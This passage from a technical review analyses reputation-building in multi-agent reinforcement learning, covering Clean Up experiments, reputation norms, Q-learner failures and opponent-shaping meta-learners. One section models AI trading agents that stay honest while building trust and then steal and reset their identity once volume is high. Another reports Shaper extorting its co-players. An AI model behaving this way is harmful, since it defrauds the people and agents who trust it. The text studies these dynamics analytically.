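Here rₑ is the reward from the game, c is a tally of the agent's own cleaning, and c̄ is its group's average tally, as far as the agent can observe it. The value of a ranged from 2.4 to 3.0, and b from 0.16 to 0.20. Falling behind the group therefore reduced an agent's reward about 15 times as much as getting ahead by the same amount. McKee and colleagues intend the penalty for falling behind to represent a dislike of having a worse reputation than one's peers, and the penalty for getting ahead to represent a dislike of being exploited.

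The tally started at zero in every episode. At each step, the program multiplied it by 0.97 and added 1 if the agent was cleaning. A step of cleaning lost half its weight after about 23 steps and over 95% after 100, so the agents had something closer to a measure of who had been helping lately than to a lasting record.

In the identifiable condition, each agent received information about every group member's contributions. In the anonymous condition, it received this information only about members within nine cells. After training, the researchers divided each population into 24 fixed groups and measured the groups' performance over seven episodes, with no further learning.

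The 120 human participants also played in groups of five. Each group played seven episodes in each condition, and half the groups started with the anonymous one. In the identifiable condition, every player had a different colour, and bars on the screen showed everyone's contribution. In the anonymous condition, the other players all looked the same, and participants saw only their own bar. They received half a penny per point and nothing for having a good reputation.

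| Group average per episode | Agents, identifiable | Agents, anonymous | People, identifiable | People, anonymous |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Points | 604 | 339 | 1,227 | 982 |
| Steps spent cleaning | 422 | 299 | 396 | 337 |
| Turn-taking (0 = one member takes every turn, 1 = full rotation) | 0.75 | 0.56 | 0.62 | 0.58 |
| Territoriality (0 = same cleaning areas, 1 = separate areas) | 0.42 | 0.58 | 0.36 | 0.42 |

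Identifiable groups of agents cleaned 41% more than anonymous ones and earned 78% more points. For people, the differences were 18% and 25%. The agents' scores can't be compared directly with the people's because the two versions of the game differed in length and in how fast apples grew. Identifiable groups also took turns at the river more. McKee and colleagues estimate that turn-taking accounted for nearly half of the agents' gain in points and somewhat under a third of the people's.

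The results for agents are weak evidence about whether agents learn to build reputations, because the researchers wrote the motive into the reward. An agent lost reward for falling behind its group whether or not its partners treated it differently, so it had a reason to clean even if q was zero. Both conditions included this motive, so the experiment measured the effect of giving agents more information for comparing themselves with their group. In the anonymous condition, an agent picking apples far from the river would not register the cleaning others did there. It would then underestimate the group's average, so its penalty for not cleaning would be too small. This could explain much of the difference between the conditions, even if no agent recognised another.

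Training also gave the agents almost no opportunity to build a reputation that lasted beyond an episode. The program redrew the groups every episode, so any given member of the population had only a 4 in 119 chance, or about 1 in 30, of being in an agent's next group. The tally did not carry over either. Only the network's weights were certain to, since McKee and colleagues do not state whether the program cleared each agent's recurrent memory between episodes. Even if that memory was kept, it could hardly have supported a reputation, because the program ran 2,000 games in parallel. Each agent was playing in about 83 of them at once and had no single sequence of encounters to remember. The groups did stay together for the final seven episodes, but by then the agents had stopped learning.

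Unlike the learning agents, the human participants stayed in the same group, remembered earlier episodes, and added up their earnings over the whole session. They could therefore reasonably expect that laziness in one episode would affect how the group behaved in the next. When asked how much they cared what others thought of their cleaning, they averaged 4.0 on a seven-point scale in the identifiable condition and 1.8 in the anonymous one. The human results are better evidence for reputation-building than the agents' results, but the colours and the contribution bars changed together, so the experiment can't separate the effect of recognising players from the effect of having information about their contributions.

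### Identities that agents can drop or multiply

A persistent identity disciplines an agent only if the agent can't easily get rid of it. In training, a programmer who reassigns the avatars' colours at every reset gives every agent a new identity. On a trading platform, a seller with bad reviews may be able to open a new account, a practice known as whitewashing. *Tempting the Agent* (Gatta, Naviglio and Tarantelli, 2026) cites *The Social Cost of Cheap Pseudonyms* (Friedman and Resnick, 2001), among other works, for the point that reputation disciplines agents less when identities are easy to replace.

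In Mailath and Samuelson's example, a firm earns 2 per period by serving trusting customers well, but 3 by cheating them with low effort. If a new name costs nothing and customers trust new names immediately, the firm can earn 3 every period by cheating and then changing its name.

Customers can protect themselves by distrusting newcomers. Suppose they buy only the standard product from any name that is less than T periods old, which earns the firm 1 per period. Cheating then gains the firm 1 now and loses it 1 in each of the next T periods. With γ = 0.9, two periods of distrust are enough to deter cheating, since 0.9 + 0.81 is more than 1. With γ = 0.6, it takes three. But customers can't tell a cheat with a new name from a real newcomer, so honest new firms face the same T periods of distrust.

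Gatta and colleagues model a market in which the amount an agent can steal grows with its reputation. They have in mind AI agents that sell services and handle payments under identities that nobody has tied to a person or company. Customers entrust each agent with a volume of business v, which depends on the agent's average rating and the length of its track record. An honest agent earns a fee f per unit of volume. A dishonest agent takes a share θ of the current volume, pays a cost κ to re-enter the market, and starts again with a small volume v₀.

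The condition for honesty is simplest when reputations change very slowly and an agent with a new identity would behave honestly. Writing γ for the discount factor, honesty is then at least as good as theft if

f·v/(1−γ) ≥ θ·v − κ + γ·f·v₀/(1−γ).

The left side is the value of all future fees under the current identity. The right side is the value of the theft, minus the cost of re-entry, plus the fees the agent will earn under its new identity.

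A better reputation raises both sides of the condition. If θ is below f/(1−γ), it raises the left side faster, so greater trust gives the agent more reason to be honest. If θ is above f/(1−γ), greater trust makes theft more tempting. Gatta and colleagues' baseline values are θ = 0.7, f = 0.06, κ = 0.05 and v₀ = 0.01, with volume on a scale from 0 to 1. With γ = 0.9, f/(1−γ) is 0.6, and the condition holds only up to a volume of about 0.45. An agent would therefore behave well while building its reputation and steal once its volume passed that level. With γ = 0.95, f/(1−γ) is 1.2, and the agent stays honest at any volume.

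A marketplace can also demand a deposit, proportional to volume, that an agent forfeits if it steals. In the example with γ = 0.9, if tying up money costs the agent 3% of the deposit per period, a deposit of about 8% of volume is enough to make honesty the better choice at every volume. But deposits make honest business less profitable, and in the model a larger deposit never increases the effort honest agents put into their work and may reduce it.

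Gatta and colleagues compare a thief that has to start again under a new identity, losing its rating and its whole track record, with one that keeps its identity and track record but gets a lower rating. Having to start again is the harsher punishment for agents with well-developed reputations, and in the numerical solutions it generally deters theft in more cases. But this assumes that somebody can force the thief to start again. A thief that could choose would keep its old identity if it still attracted more business than a new one and drop it otherwise, so having the choice can only make theft more attractive.

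All of this is theory and computation, without data from real markets. The simple condition above also becomes less accurate as reputations change faster.

One owner may also run many identities at once. Gatta and colleagues mention that such an owner could manipulate ratings or generate fake activity, but they leave this out of their model. Multiple identities also make a reputation less worth building. Suppose a store trades equally often under ten names, and entrants see every fight but judge each name separately. A fight under one name then affects only one later encounter in ten (q = 1/10), so the store needs a γ of about 0.87. If entrants could tell that all ten names belonged to the same store, the threshold would fall back to 0.4.

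## Shared reputation records and why learners often fail to use them

When 20 entrants each remember only their own dealings with a store, a price war is worthwhile for the store only if its discount factor γ is above about 0.93 per encounter. A shared record lowers this threshold because entrants can look up conduct they never witnessed. Researchers call cooperation that rests on such records indirect reciprocity. According to *The evolution of indirect reciprocity under action and assessment generosity*, indirect reciprocity draws on a group's collective memory.

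### How a public record works

The simplest record labels each agent good or bad. When two agents meet, each looks up the other's label and applies an action rule, such as helping good partners and refusing bad ones. An assessment rule then gives each agent a new label based on what it did. An agent that follows these rules doesn't need to remember anyone it has met. *Exact conditions for evolutionary stability in indirect reciprocity under noise* uses "social norm" for the action and assessment rules together, but papers on learning agents often use "norm" for the assessment rule alone.

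Several common norms take into account what the agent did and which label its partner had. *When do stereotypes undermine indirect reciprocity?* compares four of them:

| Norm | Helps a good partner | Refuses a good partner | Helps a bad partner | Refuses a bad partner |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stern judging | good | bad | bad | good |
| Simple standing | good | bad | good | good |
| Shunning | good | bad | bad | bad |
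| Scoring | good | bad | good | bad |

The norms differ only in how they treat an agent that meets a bad partner. Under scoring, an agent that refuses to help a known cheat gets the same bad label as the cheat, so it has a reason to help everyone, and cheats go unpunished. Stern judging lets the agent refuse without harming its own reputation. *Stern-Judging* (Pacheco, Santos and Chalub, 2006) found that this norm emerged from selection and mutation in an evolutionary model. The paper describes the norm as combining implacable punishment with prompt forgiveness, since a bad agent can regain a good label by helping one good partner.

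A norm can also depend on whether the partner belongs to the agent's group. Smit and Santos (2024), in *Learning Fair Cooperation in Mixed-Motive Games with Indirect Reciprocity*, consider one that applies stern judging within a group and simple standing towards outsiders. Under this norm, an agent would lose its good label for helping a bad member of its own group but keep it for helping a bad outsider.

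The investment condition takes a simple form under stern judging. Suppose that helping costs 1 and gives the partner b, and that q is again the chance that a later partner knows the agent's label and acts on it. Helping a good partner costs the agent 1 now. In the next encounter, its good label brings it q·b more on average than a bad label would. The effect stops there, because the following label depends only on what the agent does next and on whom it meets. Helping is therefore worthwhile if

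γ·q·b > 1.

With γ = 0.99 and b = 5, the agent should help if q, the fraction of its partners that respond to labels, is above about 0.2. With b = 10, the threshold is about 0.1.

### Ten learners with a ready-made norm

In the experiment described earlier, with ten Q-learners and γ = 0.99, Anastassacos and colleagues tested whether agents would learn to use such a record. A central program labelled the agents by stern judging and got about one label in a thousand wrong. The agents therefore had a good norm from the start and only had to learn how to act on the labels.

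The agents mostly failed to cooperate, with cooperation reaching only about 40% even when the benefit of helping was ten times its cost. When the benefit was five times the cost, they did about as badly under stern judging as under a norm that gave everyone a bad label. Evolutionary models predict much more cooperation at that ratio. Anastassacos and colleagues give the prediction as 70% in one place and 75% in another, citing *Social Norms of Cooperation in Small-Scale Societies* (Santos, Santos and Pacheco, 2016) for the higher figure.

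Their main explanation is that defection remains an equilibrium even under an effective norm. If everyone always defects, a good label brings no help, so q is zero and an agent that cooperates loses 1 each time. The labels also no longer help predict behavior, because stern judging gives a defector a bad label if its last partner was good and a good label if its last partner was bad.

Anastassacos and colleagues compare the situation to a stag hunt, a game in which each hunter chooses between stag and hare. Hunting stag is best if the others do too, but a hunter who tries it alone catches nothing, while anyone can catch a hare alone. Similarly, a reputation system makes cooperation worthwhile only if enough agents already respond to labels. Agents behave erratically early in training, which makes cooperation look like a bad choice, and it becomes even less worthwhile as they learn to defect.

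Agents in the evolutionary models also have an easier learning problem, because they copy the strategies of agents that do well. A strategy's total payoff includes any help that its good reputation attracted, so an imitator doesn't need to work out which action earned the help. A Q-learner compares individual actions, so it has to trace the help back to an earlier sacrifice.

### The missing label in the learner's state

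Whether a Q-learner can do this depends on its state, the information it uses to look up values in its table. Anastassacos and colleagues describe the state in two ways. In their general framework, an action rule can depend on the agent's own label as well as its partner's, which allows 16 rules. But when they describe the learning algorithm, they define the states as the opponents' reputations. A table with only those two states can express just four of the 16 rules: always cooperate, always defect, cooperate only with good partners, and cooperate only with bad partners. These are also the four rules they discuss when reporting what the agents learned, so an agent's own label was probably not part of its state.

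Anastassacos and colleagues do not discuss what follows from this, but the learning rule makes it possible to work it out. Let r be whatever the agent receives from its partner's action, s′ the next state, and V(s′) the agent's best estimate for that state. The targets for the two actions are then

cooperate: r − 1 + γ·V(s′)

defect: r + γ·V(s′).

The agent's action changes its own label, but the next state, s′, is the label of its next partner. The program picks that partner at random, and the partner's label depends on what the partner did. So the future term γ·V(s′) is the same on average for both actions, and defecting looks better by exactly 1. Raising γ doesn't change this, nor does an audience that always responds to labels. The reward for a good label arrives in the next encounter, but the learning rule credits it to the agent's action in that encounter rather than the one that earned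 the label.

*Learning to cooperate in a changing world* (2026) uses a state that avoids this problem. Its Q-learners see one of four states, GG, GB, BG or BB, where the first letter is the agent's own label and the second is its assessment of its partner. Under stern judging, an agent that helps a good partner moves to a state where its own label is good. If partners respond to labels, that state is worth q·b more than the corresponding state with a bad label. Cooperating then changes the target by −1 + γ·q·b, which is positive exactly when the investment condition holds. Players in this model see a partner's label only some of the time and otherwise treat the partner as good, so a bad label does not harm an agent when its partner doesn't see it.

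Adding an agent's own label to its state lets it learn the value of a good reputation, but only if a good label is worth more than a bad one. Among agents that always defect, both labels are worth the same, so the learner will correctly conclude that it gains nothing by helping.

The derivation explains the failures better than the successes. Strictly, it implies no cooperation beyond random exploration at any benefit-to-cost ratio, yet Anastassacos and colleagues measured 40% cooperation at a ratio of ten. This may be because the derivation assumes steady behaviour, while a learner's behaviour changes faster than some of its estimates. Suppose an agent has been cooperating, and its good label has brought it help. If it switches to defecting, its label turns bad and its estimate of the value of defecting soon falls. Its estimate for cooperating, which it now rarely updates, still reflects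 the earlier help, so it may switch back. The same process might explain why Q-learners in Krueger and colleagues' experiments sacrificed present reward with γ set to 0. A simple test would be to repeat the experiment with and without the agent's own label in the state.

### Fixed cooperators and introspective rewards

Anastassacos and colleagues tried two remedies at a benefit-to-cost ratio of 5. For the first, they replaced some of the learners with fixed agents that always helped good partners and refused bad ones, and extended training to 50,000 episodes. Cooperation rose abruptly once fixed agents made up 20% of the population, and the same proportion worked in populations of other sizes. Most learners adopted the fixed agents' rule. Unconditional cooperation did not take over, because an agent that helps a bad partner loses its good label. Under the norm that gave everyone a bad label,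 the fixed agents did not have this effect.

The 20% threshold is close to what the investment condition predicts. With two fixed agents among ten, a learner has a 2 in 9 chance of meeting one next, so a good label is worth at least 0.99 × 2/9 × 5, or about 1.1, which is just more than the payoff lost by helping. With one fixed agent, it might be worth only 0.55. This match suggests that the learners were somehow responding to the later benefit, which is hard to explain if their tables left out their own labels and their estimates never lagged.

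The other remedy was an introspective reward. Each agent's reward became a mixture of U, its actual payoff, and S, the payoff it would get from playing against itself:

R = α·U + (1−α)·S.

Cooperation rose to 75% at most. As printed, the paper's formula gives introspection less weight as α rises, but the discussion treats a higher α as more introspection. The paper also gives the best α as 0.8 in one passage and 0.6 in another.

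An agent that cooperates with a copy of itself gets 5 − 1 = 4, while one that defects gets 0. Introspection therefore rewards cooperation whether or not real partners respond to labels. But it doesn't determine what the labels mean, and some agents learned to help partners labelled good while others learned to help partners labelled bad. Either convention can support cooperation if everyone shares it, but a population divided between them can't cooperate consistently. A small number of fixed agents can lead the population to a single convention. When Anastassacos and colleagues combined introspection with 5% fixed agents, cooperation reached at least 90%.

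Cooperation was much harder to achieve when the agents also had to learn how to assign labels. After each encounter, a randomly chosen third agent judged both players but received no reward for judging well. Without help, the population quickly settled on defection, which made the labels meaningless and left the judges nothing useful to learn. Even with half the population fixed, cooperation among the learners reached only 30%. Adding introspection raised it to 80%. In these runs, the agents adopted scoring as their norm about 75% of the time, perhaps because it requires a judge to know only what an agent did.

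### Reputation systems since 2025

Four later systems differ in who assigns reputations and what an agent gains from a good one. *Bottom-Up Reputation Promotes Cooperation with Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (Ren, Li and colleagues, 2025) introduces LR2, in which agents learn to rate their neighbours. *Learning to Cooperate with Emergent Reputation via Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (Song, Huang and colleagues, 2026) presents COOPER, in which agents also learn how to combine their own ratings with gossip. *Gossip Agents* (Wu and Silva, 2026) keeps the rating rule fixed and varies how far opinions spread. *Emergence of cooperation* (Zhao, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) uses reputation to change how much agents care about their neighbours' payoffs.

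| System | Who or what assigns reputations | When they start afresh | What a good reputation brings | Cooperation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ren and colleagues | Neighbours, by a learned rule | Every 20 steps | A larger reward from each game | 98%, against 0% without reputation |
| Song and colleagues | Every agent, by a learned rule and gossip | Every 50 steps | Only better treatment | 73%, above all baselines |
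| Wu and Silva | Every agent, by a fixed rule and gossip | Every 1,000 steps | Extra reward at every step | About 95%, against almost none |
| Zhao and colleagues | A fixed rule: up for cooperating, down for defecting | Never | Neighbours that care more about one another's payoffs | 100% when temptation is low, 0% when it is high |

The games differ too much to rank the systems by their percentages. The column on what a good reputation brings matters more, because an agent rewarded for its reputation has a reason to behave well even if its partners ignore that reputation.

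### When good standing is itself rewarded

Ren and colleagues place 400 agents on a grid, where each plays a prisoner's dilemma with its four neighbours. An agent's reputation P, between 0 and 1, is a running average of its neighbours' ratings. The program multiplies the agent's reward from the game by

β + (1−β)·P.

With β = 0.5, one of the values tested, an agent with a perfect reputation keeps its whole reward and one with the worst reputation keeps half. Suppose mutual cooperation gives each agent a reward of 1 and defecting against a cooperator gives 1.3. Among cooperators, an agent that cooperates and has a perfect reputation receives 1 per game, while a defector with the worst reputation receives 0.65. Cooperating is therefore better even if the neighbours keep cooperating with the defector.

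Ren and colleagues also ran a version in which agents could see reputations but received only the ordinary game reward. This is the most informative comparison for reputation-building because a good reputation could benefit an agent only by changing how its neighbours behaved. When defecting against a cooperator earned 1.1 and cooperating with a defector lost 0.1, these agents cooperated 95% of the time, compared with 0% for agents that saw only their neighbours' past actions. When the gain was 1.3 and the loss was 0.3, their cooperation fell to 0%, while agents with the modified reward still reached 98%. The agents' inputs included their own reputation, so missing reputation information can't explain the failure.

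The learned ratings seem to have contributed less than the modified reward. In a slightly harder game, LR2 reached 82% cooperation when the temptation payoff was 1.30 and 15% when it was 1.37. Replacing the learned ratings with scoring gave 80% and 11%. Stern judging gave 0% in both cases, probably because each agent had to choose a single action for all four neighbours. An agent with both good and bad neighbours could not help some and refuse others, so any action would be judged bad toward at least one of them.

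LR2 also depended heavily on every agent taking part. At a temptation of 1.30, cooperation fell from 82% to 35% when 10% of the agents optimised only the game reward, and to 0% when 30% did. Cooperation also fell to 1% when each agent had eight neighbours instead of four.

Wu and Silva add reputation directly to the reward. Fifteen agents play a prisoner's dilemma in randomly drawn groups of five. An agent's opinion of another player rises when it sees that player cooperate, and falls when that player defects against it while it cooperates. After agents average their opinions with those of others within range, the program adds each agent's resulting reputation, a number between −1 and 1, to its reward at every step. Defecting always raises the game payoff by exactly 1, but an established cooperator can gain as much as 2 more per step from reputation than an established exploiter. As with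 McKee and colleagues' Clean Up agents, which also had a built-in motive, the high level of cooperation therefore doesn't show that agents were giving up reward now so that others would treat them better later.

How far gossip travelled made little difference in this game, perhaps because each agent watched four others in every round and soon had first-hand knowledge of most of the population. It mattered more in Harvest, a game in which ten agents collect apples that grow back more slowly when few are left nearby. Agents lose standing for taking one of the last two apples in view or for using a beam to temporarily remove a well-regarded player. The average return per agent rose above 110 with reputation, compared with about 50 without it. When opinions reached everyone, agents aimed their beams more accurately at players with bad reputations. This is evidence that agents did act on the record,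 although they were still rewarded for good standing. Returns were also less equal, and Wu and Silva suggest this may be because everyone could identify a disreputable player and repeatedly exclude them.

In the model of Zhao and colleagues, ten thousand Q-learners play with their neighbours on a grid. Each learns from a mixture of its own payoff and its neighbours' average payoff, giving more weight to the neighbours' payoffs the better their reputations are. Agents choose their actions according to how many nearby agents are cooperating, without looking at anyone's reputation.

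Mutual cooperation was worth 1, and defecting against a cooperator was worth 1 + b. Every population could reach full cooperation for b up to 0.42, but beyond that cooperation collapsed abruptly. At b = 0.47, some runs ended with about 80% cooperation and others with none, depending on the random starting conditions. Zhao and colleagues calculate that cooperating raises an agent's mixed reward when its neighbours' average reputation exceeds 4b/(1+5b), which is about 0.54 for b = 0.42. Cooperation also needed a high discount factor and slow learning. An agent might benefit from a good reputation by making its neighbours more considerate, but the experiments don't separate this from the effect of caring about one's neighbours.

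### When good standing only earns better treatment

Song and colleagues add no reward for reputation, so a good reputation can benefit their agents only through how others act. Their clearest evidence comes from placing a single COOPER learner among nine fixed agents that defect unless a partner's reputation is above 0.5. Reputations start at 0, and each cooperative act raises the partner's rating of the learner by 0.25. The learner built a reputation by cooperating at a loss until the others began to cooperate with it. Their cooperation made up for the early loss, and the learner earned more than the baseline learners did.

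Gossip probably made early cooperation worthwhile. Each cooperative act took 0.3 from the helper and gave the partner 0.5, and any two agents met about five times per episode. If each partner had relied only on its own experience, the learner would have had to help it three times, losing 0.9, before gaining 0.2 from each of the two remaining encounters. With gossip, helping one agent also improved the learner's standing with others. The fixed agents also made the problem easier because they responded to reputation from the beginning, so the learner only had to discover that they did.

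When all ten agents were COOPER learners, they cooperated in 73% of their actions on a network with a few highly connected members. But the norm they learned was unfamiliar. In fully connected populations, agents tended to defect after mutual cooperation and cooperate after mutual defection. Song and colleagues roughly summarise the rule this way: an agent cooperates with a partner whose rating is high, lowers that partner's rating after helping and raises it after refusing. The rating therefore tracks whose turn it is to receive help. Under this simplified rule, an agent's standing depends on how its partner has treated it rather than on its own actions, so it can't build a reputation by making sacrifices.

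Song and colleagues' worked example doesn't support their claim that this policy is an equilibrium. Two players who follow the policy alternate between mutual cooperation, worth 0.2 to each, and mutual defection, worth 0, so each averages 0.1 per round. A player that always defects against a follower gets 0.5 every second round and averages 0.25. The example covers only a player that defects once and then returns to the policy.

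Some of the cooperation may also be direct reciprocity. Agents remembered their last two encounters with each partner and used them to update that partner's rating. Cooperation did not emerge when Song and colleagues removed this part of the system, and it fell substantially when they removed gossip. With the same amount of training, cooperation was also lower in larger populations, at 40% with 30 agents and 34% with 60, even though longer episodes kept each pair of agents meeting about five times. Song and colleagues suspect that gossip takes too long to spread through a larger network. When agents could manipulate the ratings they passed on, cooperation in the group of ten fell from 73% to 47%.

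The rating agents started each episode with affected the results. Ratings ran from −1 to 1, and the 73% figure came from starting every agent at 0. Starting them all at −1 gave 56%, random values gave 48%, and starting them all at 1 gave 38%. Song and colleagues conjecture that when everyone starts at 1, ratings can only fall, which makes it harder to tell good partners from bad.

In the three systems that use episodes, a good reputation lasts at most 20, 50 or 1,000 steps, depending on the system. Zhao and colleagues' model runs without resets, so reputations can accumulate for as long as the simulation lasts. In its bistable range, cooperation could take around 100,000 steps to recover from an early collapse, far longer than any episode in the other three systems.

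## Meta-learning that sums reward over several episodes

An agent's actions can have effects that last beyond a reset, because they change a co-player's weights. An ordinary learner's update leaves out any reward that results from this change. Opponent-shaping methods include that reward in the objective, so agents trained with them try to influence what their co-players learn. Such an agent can have a reason to accept a loss in one episode if doing so changes how the co-player behaves in the next.

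### Looking one update ahead

Foerster, Chen and colleagues (2017), in *Learning with Opponent-Learning Awareness*, introduced an early method of this kind, LOLA. A naive learner increases V(θ₁, θ₂), its return given its own weights θ₁ and its co-player's weights θ₂. A LOLA agent instead increases

V(θ₁, θ₂ + Δθ₂),

where Δθ₂ is the update it expects the co-player to make next. That update depends on how the LOLA agent plays, so its gradient has an extra term, the product that the store's ordinary update left out.

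The chain-store game shows how large the extra term is. Suppose that a store fights with probability f, and that the same entrant comes in with probability e in every episode. With Selten's payoffs, their returns are

store: 5 − 3e − 2ef

entrant: 1 + e·(1 − 2f).

After each episode, a naive entrant with learning rate α changes e by α·(1 − 2f), so it enters more often if the store usually shares and less often if it usually fights. For the store, raising f changes the current episode's return at a rate of −2e, and LOLA adds α·(6 + 4f) to this. With e = 0.9, f = 0 and α = 0.01, the two terms are −1.8 and +0.06. The store still learns to share because one small update barely deters the entrant.

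In the version of the repeated prisoner's dilemma usually used in these experiments, two cooperators get −1 each and two defectors get −2 each, while a defector who meets a cooperator gets 0 and the cooperator gets −3. Over 50 training runs, Foerster and colleagues' naive learners mostly ended in mutual defection, but pairs of LOLA agents, which look only one update ahead, mostly learned tit-for-tat.

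LOLA relies on an assumption about how its co-player learns, namely that it is a naive learner. This is wrong whenever two LOLA agents meet. *COLA* (Willi, Letcher et al., 2022) describes the resulting behaviour as "arrogant", since each agent's update assumes it can shape the other without adapting in turn. *Model-Free Opponent Shaping* (Lu, Willi et al., 2022) reports an extreme case in the game of chicken, where each driver can swerve or go straight and both score −100 if they crash. Going straight worked well for LOLA against most other learners, but two LOLA agents playing each other averaged about −86 each.

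### Maximising the return of a whole trial

Small updates matter more if the objective covers many of them. Suppose the store meets the same naive entrant for 100 episodes and fights every time, which lowers e by 0.01 after each episode. The store earns 0.5 in the first episode, when sharing would have earned it 2.3, and fighting doesn't earn more per episode than sharing until the 32nd. Always fighting earns more in total if the series lasts at least 63 episodes, and over all 100 it earns about 295, compared with about 202 for always sharing.

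Lu and colleagues' method, M-FOS, and the later Shaper method of Khan and colleagues both maximise a total of this kind. The series of episodes with one co-player is a trial, and the agent that learns from whole trials is a meta-learner. One trial of Shaper goes as follows:

1. The program draws a new co-player and sets the meta-learner's working memory to zero.
2. It resets the environment, clears the co-player's working memory and runs an episode.
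3. The co-player updates its weights to increase its own return.
4. The program adds the meta-learner's return from the episode, Jₑ, to a running total. It leaves the meta-learner's working memory as it is.
5. Steps 2 to 4 repeat until the trial ends, after 100 episodes of 100 rounds each in the prisoner's dilemma.
6. The program updates the meta-learner's weights to increase the trial return, J̄ = Σ Jₑ.

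With this objective, the discount factor γ between episodes is 1 instead of 0 until the trial ends. M-FOS has a similar loop, and Lu and colleagues set its discount factor to 0.99 per episode in the version they trained with policy gradients.

The co-player's weights are the only record of the meta-learner's past conduct, because step 2 deletes everything else the co-player could have used to remember it. This record consists only of a changed tendency to act, with no list of past acts, label of good or bad, or name of the agent that caused the change.

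The two methods differ in how the meta-learner uses this record. M-FOS has an outer policy that determines before each episode how an inner policy will play. In the simple matrix games, the outer policy receives both players' latest policies as input. Shaper has a single recurrent network, which has to infer from play what the co-player has learned.

Khan and colleagues trained Shaper with evolution strategies. This method tries many random variations of the meta-learner's weights, scores each one by its trial return and moves the weights towards the better ones. In the prisoner's dilemma, it used 1,000 variations at a time for 5,000 generations. Because the score covers the whole trial, the method doesn't have to link a late reward to an early sacrifice, which was difficult for the Q-learners with reputation labels. In a longer game on a grid, M-FOS earned 15.5 per episode when Khan and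 colleagues trained it with evolution strategies, but only 7.4 when they used policy gradients.

### What the meta-learners earned

Khan and colleagues tested the trained agents against 20 new naive learners in the prisoner's dilemma and in matching pennies. In matching pennies, each player chooses heads or tails. One player wins 1 from the other if the choices match and loses 1 if they differ. The comparison includes Good Shepherd (GS), an earlier method that also learns from whole trials but remembers at most the previous round.

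| Agent | Prisoner's dilemma: agent | Prisoner's dilemma: co-player | Matching pennies: agent | Matching pennies: co-player |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shaper | −0.1 | −2.8 | 0.9 | −0.9 |
| M-FOS | −0.6 | −2.3 | 0.8 | −0.8 |
| GS | −1.0 | −1.3 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| Naive learner | −2.0 | −2.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 |

Two naive learners ended at (−2, −2) per round, the payoff for mutual defection. GS did better with almost no memory, which suggests that the cross-episode objective accounts for much of the improvement. Shaper did better still, but its co-player ended up with −2.8, less than the −2 it could have guaranteed by always defecting. Shaping can therefore end in extortion, where one agent gets the other to cooperate and keeps most of the benefit.

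Results were more even between two meta-learners, with two M-FOS agents averaging −1.01, close to full cooperation. Lu and colleagues started each M-FOS agent against naive learners and gradually replaced these with other M-FOS agents. They also present M-FOS as the first algorithm to exploit LOLA. When trained with a genetic algorithm, M-FOS earned −0.73 and LOLA earned −2.09, but with policy gradients the two earned almost the same, −1.03 and −1.02.

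A meta-learner can also raise its payoff in ways that depend little on how a partner responds to its conduct. In the grid version of the prisoner's dilemma, agents collect "cooperate" and "defect" coins, and the mixture they hold sets their probability of cooperating when they interact. Shaper earned 22.4 per episode and its co-player 21.5, compared with 5.6 each for two naive learners. But Shaper achieved this partly by picking up almost all the coins early in a trial, especially the defect coins. The co-player learned to cooperate because mostly cooperate coins were left.

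The Coin Game, a standard test in this field, has a different problem. It is a poor test of whether agents need memory, because the environment itself contains a short-lived record of what they did. Two agents move around a small grid and gain 1 for any coin they pick up, but if the coin is the other agent's colour, the other agent loses 2. GS did about as well as Shaper in this game, even though it couldn't remember who had taken what. Khan and colleagues explain that the positions of agents and coins often reveal past actions. For example, if both agents and a coin are on the same square, one of the agents has probably just taken the other's coin.

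### What memory across episodes adds

Khan and colleagues ran two tests of whether Shaper needs to remember earlier episodes. The labels in their text don't match those in their results table, so the comparisons need some care.

In the first test, the co-player stopped learning after two episodes of the prisoner's dilemma. To do best, Shaper had to notice this and switch to exploiting a policy that would no longer change. The full version of Shaper earned −0.8 per round, and a restricted version earned −1.25. In the table, the restricted version is Shaper without "context", or memory of earlier episodes, but the description of the experiment and the plotted results compare Shaper with GS, which also lacks a long memory within an episode. It is therefore unclear whether the agent that earned −1.25 lacked only memory between episodes or both kinds of memory.

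The second test, in matching pennies, is clearer. With short episodes, clearing Shaper's memory between episodes reduced its payoff from 0.5 to 0. With long episodes, it earned 0.5 either way. The table lists the restricted version as Shaper without "history" (memory within an episode), but the method description and training curves both show that it kept its history and lost its context (memory across episodes). One passage also gives the short setting as two episodes per trial, but the method description and curves give it as two rounds per episode, compared with 100 in the long setting. The latter is almost certainly right, since the paper's explanation depends on the length of an episode.

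Long episodes can substitute for memory across episodes because the co-player's weights don't change during an episode, so its moves show what it has learned so far. Suppose the co-player plays heads 80% of the time. An agent that knows this from earlier episodes can play heads from the start and win 0.6 per round on average. An agent with a cleared memory has to guess at first, but it can count the co-player's choices. After 11 rounds, there is about a 99% chance that heads will have been the more common choice, and in a 100-round episode the agent still has 89 rounds to use this. In a two-round episode, it sees only one move before the final round.

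This doesn't explain why the payoff in short episodes fell all the way to zero, since observing even one move has some value. The likely reason is that Shaper's weights stay fixed during a trial. Without memory of earlier episodes, it plays the same two-round strategy every time, and the co-player can learn to counter it. A co-player could in principle learn to counter a fixed 100-round strategy too, but the co-player in this experiment chose its moves from a small table, which was probably too simple to counter an opponent that adapts over 100 rounds.

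The second test removed a source of information, but Shaper maximised the return of the whole trial in both versions. Because this cross-episode objective stayed in place, the test doesn't show that long episodes can replace it.

### Shaping one partner and being known to others

A trial meets the three requirements for reputation-building in an unusual way. Later encounters count because the objective sums reward over episodes. The co-player doesn't need to recognise the meta-learner because it never meets another agent, and its learning rule makes it respond to the meta-learner's behaviour. No information about the trial reaches other agents, and the next trial begins with a co-player that has learned nothing from it.

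Shaping worked in these experiments partly because each co-player learned from only one partner. If the naive entrant instead met the ten identical stores of the earlier example, only one of which fights, it would lower e by α after the fight and raise it by α after each of the nine peaceful encounters. Over a full round, its probability of entering would rise by 8α.

An experimenter could test what a co-player has learned by introducing a stranger at the end of a trial. If the co-player treats the stranger just as it treated the meta-learner, it has learned a general habit and nothing specific to the meta-learner. A second test would introduce a new co-player that can see a record of the trial. If this newcomer behaves differently toward the meta-learner because of what it sees, the meta-learner has a reputation in the ordinary sense.

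Khan and colleagues came closest to this when they paired trained agents that had not met before and stopped all weight updates. In the grid game, two Shapers earned 16.5 each. When Shaper was paired with M-FOS, they earned only 7.3 and 5.1 respectively, not much different from two naive learners. This experiment tested whether the agents' strategies worked against unfamiliar partners, but no agent had any information about how its partner had treated others.

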